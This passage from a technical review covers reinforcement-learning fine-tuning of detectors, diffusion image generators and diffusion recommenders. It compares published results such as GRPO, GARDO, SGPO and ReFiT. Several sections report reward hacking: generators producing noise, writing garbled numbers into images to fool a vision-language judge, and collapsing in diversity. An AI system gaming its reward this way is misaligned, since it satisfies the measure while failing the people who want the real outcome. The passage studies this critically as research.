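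The reward accounts for only part of the 15-point gain in precision, because a supervised loss also taught the model to predict how well each box fits. Still, the model's recall rose from 54.4% to 67.2%. Pix2seq, an earlier detector with a network of the same size, reached a precision of 47.1% with tricks such as adding fake boxes to its training data so that it would output more boxes.

Pinto and colleagues used no KL penalty and thought it unnecessary, partly because the imitation stage gave them a good starting model. Later papers differ on whether to include one. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) includes a KL penalty when it applies GRPO to improve the position of boxes and discourage repeated ones. *GroundAnything* (2026) omits it, and its reward weights the completeness of the set of boxes at 0.7 and strict localisation at 0.3. *Artemis* (2025) describes GRPO as well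 suited to detection because explicit rules can check the answers.

### What complete annotations change

Such rules work because annotators try to mark every object that belongs to a fixed set of classes. A recommender log instead records one of many acceptable items, as if an annotator had marked one person at random in a photograph of six.

Suppose a segmentation model outlines all six people in an image perfectly. With complete annotations, the reward for panoptic quality is 6. If the annotations mark only one person, the other five outlines are each penalized by 0.3, and the reward is $1 - 5 \times 0.3 = -0.5$. Outlining a single person would earn $-0.08$ on average and an empty answer would earn 0, so training would teach the model to outline nobody. A recommender has to fill its list, so false penalties push it towards other items instead.

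Complete annotations also allow partial credit. Two answers for a crowded photograph will usually include different numbers of the objects in it, so their rewards differ and the model can learn from the difference. Under an exact-match reward, a recommender learns nothing from a group of recommendations that lacks the recorded item, because they all get the same reward.

Some vision tasks, however, lack complete annotations. A grey photograph of a car has many plausible colourings, but the training data contain only one. Likelihood training on such data often produces faded colours. In the second stage, Pinto and colleagues therefore used a reward that ignored the recorded colours and multiplied the share of vivid pixels in the output by the entropy of its hues, which is highest when seven groups of hues are equally common.

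After 1,000 updates, the share of vivid pixels had risen from 0.46 to 0.97 and the entropy from 1.03 to 1.84. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, its maximum is 1.95, so a typical image had nearly equal amounts of all seven hues. Few photographs of forests or beaches have such an even mix. The reward does not measure whether the colours suit the objects, just as intra-list distance does not measure whether anyone wants the films. Pinto and colleagues show examples that they find more appealing, but they did not ask viewers to compare them.

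The caption experiment separates a model's ability to produce a good answer from its ability to select one. Among more than 100 captions sampled from the untuned model, the best one scored higher than the tuned model's typical caption. But the untuned model's most probable caption, even out of 10,000 samples, scored much lower than the tuned model's captions.

### How a diffusion model learns from a reward

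Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. Training adds noise to real images and teaches a network to remove it, so the network learns to imitate those images, whether or not they are the kind the developer wants.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as an action. The state consists of the text prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$. The action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, which the model draws from a normal distribution around its prediction. A program scores only the finished image, and training follows

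$$A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, 50 in these experiments. As in GRPO, the advantage $A$ is a standardised reward, here relative to other images for the same prompt, and every step receives the same value.

Suppose the model predicts a brightness of 0.50 for one pixel at some step, and the random draw gives 0.56. Training moves the prediction towards 0.56 if the finished image scores above average, and away from 0.56 if it scores below average. One pixel at one step has little effect on the image, but over many samples the changes that tend to improve the reward add up.

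Breaking the process into steps also makes the probabilities easier to compute. The exact probability of a finished image is too hard to compute because many paths through the noise lead to it, but the probability of each step has a simple formula. Black and colleagues also tested a method that weights generated images by the exponential of their reward, much as Chidambaram and colleagues do. It achieved lower rewards than the step-by-step method on all three tasks. This is weak evidence against such weights in recommendation, because the usual diffusion loss only approximates the probability of an image, while a next-item model can compute the probability of an item exactly.

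Image generators can also lack a learning signal. Black and colleagues note that training only on "a dolphin riding a bike" would probably have taught the model nothing, because the original model never succeeded at that prompt. It improved because it learned from prompts with other animals and activities. Shared parameters helped here, whereas on the Office log they spread false penalties to other customers.

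### When the images become alike

Black and colleagues found that prolonged training ruined the images. A reward for image files that are hard to compress eventually produced pure noise. When the reward came from a vision-language model that checked whether an image showed the requested number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. For their examples, the researchers hand-picked the last version before the images deteriorated. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping early in this way does not address the causes.

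Fine-tuning can reduce variety even when the reward is correct. If training maximises the average reward per image, the best policy generates the highest-scoring image for a prompt every time, just as the most accurate list contains only dramas. A KL penalty with weight $\beta$ reduces this effect, but not necessarily by much. Suppose two images are equally probable at first and have rewards of 0.95 and 0.90. With $\beta = 0.01$, the ideal policy generates the first $e^{5} \approx 148$ times as often as the second. If the first image is actually the worse one, the model still generates it far more often.

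*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) measured the loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The reward was GenEval, which automatically tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. HPSv3, a model of human preferences, was not used in training. Diversity is the average cosine distance between images for the same prompt, so it resembles intra-list distance.

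| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Both GRPO versions in the table omit the division by the standard deviation. With the division and no KL penalty, diversity fell slightly further, to 15.6. The KL penalty preserved diversity but slowed progress on GenEval. All versions trained for 2,000 steps, so the comparison does not show whether the penalty works better than stopping earlier.

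GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the most suspicious rewards, which are those that rank much higher under the training reward than under two other reward models. It also multiplies positive advantages by an image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. A poor image therefore gains nothing from being different, and OneReason multiplies relevance by diversity for the same reason. GARDO's distance term raised diversity from 20.0 to 25.0. However, He and colleagues measured diversity by distances between the same image features they used in training, so the increase may overstate the difference viewers would notice. The HPSv3 score also stayed below that of the original model.

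The problem also occurs in image models that do not use denoising. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied Janus-Pro, which generates images from tokens. A reward for predicted human preference led to oversaturated colours, while rewards for showing the requested objects led to simpler and less varied scenes. Combining the two kinds of reward helped only partly. Under every reward, the model produced distorted or duplicated parts, such as extra limbs.

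The reward models could hardly have prevented this. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images with and without such defects, and the preference model scored the intact image higher in only 108 of them, little better than chance. A reward model they built to detect defects was right for 161 pairs. Adding it to the reward made images more realistic on their benchmark, although it sometimes lowered the aesthetic score.

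Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge*, blame giving every denoising step the same final reward. Images at early steps are mostly noise and have little connection with the final image, while late steps can only change details. Their method, SGPO, uses the final reward only in the middle steps. It rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise and late steps for staying close to what the original model would have produced.

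They compared methods after training each to an aesthetic score of about 6, up from 5.5. The original model scored 0.646 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference between images, compared with 0.601 for the method of Black and colleagues and 0.653 for SGPO. The weakest of the other methods scored 0.517, and the baselines often repeated a few backgrounds and layouts. But SGPO also rewards variety in the middle steps and closeness to the original model in the final steps, so its success does not prove that the shared reward caused the collapse. *PAST* (2026), which proposes extra rewards for intermediate steps, still describes reward hacking in diffusion models as unresolved.

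### From image generators back to recommenders

Some recommenders, such as DiffRec and CF-Diff, are diffusion models too. They represent a user's history as a row of zeros and ones, with one entry per item. They add noise to the row and learn to restore it. The restored values are the items' scores, and the system recommends the highest-scoring items the user has not yet chosen.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion-Based Recommender Systems via Reinforcement Learning with Reward Function Optimization*, apply the method of Black and colleagues to such models. Their system, ReFiT, gives a reward only for the final recommendations:

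$$r = \alpha N_K + (1-\alpha) N_{\text{sim-}K}$$

Here $N_K$ is the number of the top $K$ items that appear in the user's training data, and $N_{\text{sim-}K}$ is the number of matches with the data of the ten users with the most similar histories. With six matches in the user's own data, ten in the similar users' data and $\alpha = 0.5$, the reward is 8. ReFiT needs no reward model or new data.

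The second term gives credit for plausible items that are missing from the user's own data. Chen and colleagues later suggested such credit to reduce false penalties. In ReFiT, the term had a small effect. On MovieLens-1M, NDCG@10 was 0.0927 with the term and 0.0919 without it, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.0012. The differences on the other two logs in this comparison were also smaller than the variation between runs.

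The paper's main reported gain, up to 36.3% in NDCG@20, comes from YooChoose, a log of short sessions, where ReFiT raised the score of the diffusion recommender DreamRec from 0.0223 to 0.0304. This comparison is between DreamRec with and without fine-tuning and includes no other sequential recommender, such as SASRec, although the abstract describes gains over "strong competitors".

The published scores are also not quite consistent. If each test case has one correct item, as is usual in sequential recommendation, a hit between positions 11 and 20 adds at most 0.28 to NDCG. ReFiT's recall was 0.0397 for ten recommendations and 0.0648 for twenty, and its NDCG@10 was 0.0225. Its NDCG@20 could then be at most about 0.0295, a gain of 32%.

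YooChoose is also an exception. On the other two sequential logs, NDCG@20 rose by 9% and 10%, though on one of them, KuaiRec, NDCG@10 fell from 0.0167 to 0.0154. In the remaining tasks, which included recommending places to visit and making recommendations from social connections, NDCG@20 rose by 0.3% to 2.7%.

For DiffRec and CF-Diff, Hou and colleagues checked whether longer training alone could explain the gains. Continuing to train DiffRec with the ordinary loss lowered its NDCG@20 on all three logs, so the reward contributed to its gains. They report no such check for DreamRec, which had the largest gain.

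These experiments measured accuracy but not diversity or popularity bias. The similar-user term may favour popular items, since those appear in more histories. ReFiT's reward depends only on the finished list, so it could include other goals, such as intra-list distance, but Hou and colleagues did not try this.
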